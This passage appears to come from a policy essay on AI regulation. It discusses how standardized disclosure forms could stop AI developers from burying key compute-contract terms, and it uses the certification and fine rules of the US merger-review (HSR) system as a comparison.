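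Companies can also make a report hard to use without leaving anything out. A developer could attach a 400-page contract with a clause on page 312 that lets the supplier veto the release of certain models. A standard form makes this harder because every company has to put the important terms in the same boxes: who the parties are, how many chips are involved, when they arrive, whether the deal is exclusive, who else has a say and what it costs to leave. Staff could then compare forms across years and developers, and check the full contract if something looked odd.

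The merger system also requires an officer or director to certify that the form is complete and accurate, and a company that gives false information or omits something required risks fines of more than $50,000 a day, according to Davis Polk's *Parties Sue FTC Seeking To Enjoin Implementation Of New HSR Rules* (2025). A developer with billions in revenue might treat the fines as a business expense, but an executive who knowingly signs a false certification could face up to five years in prison for lying to a federal agency.

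Neither penalty does much about vague descriptions, which can be perfectly true.
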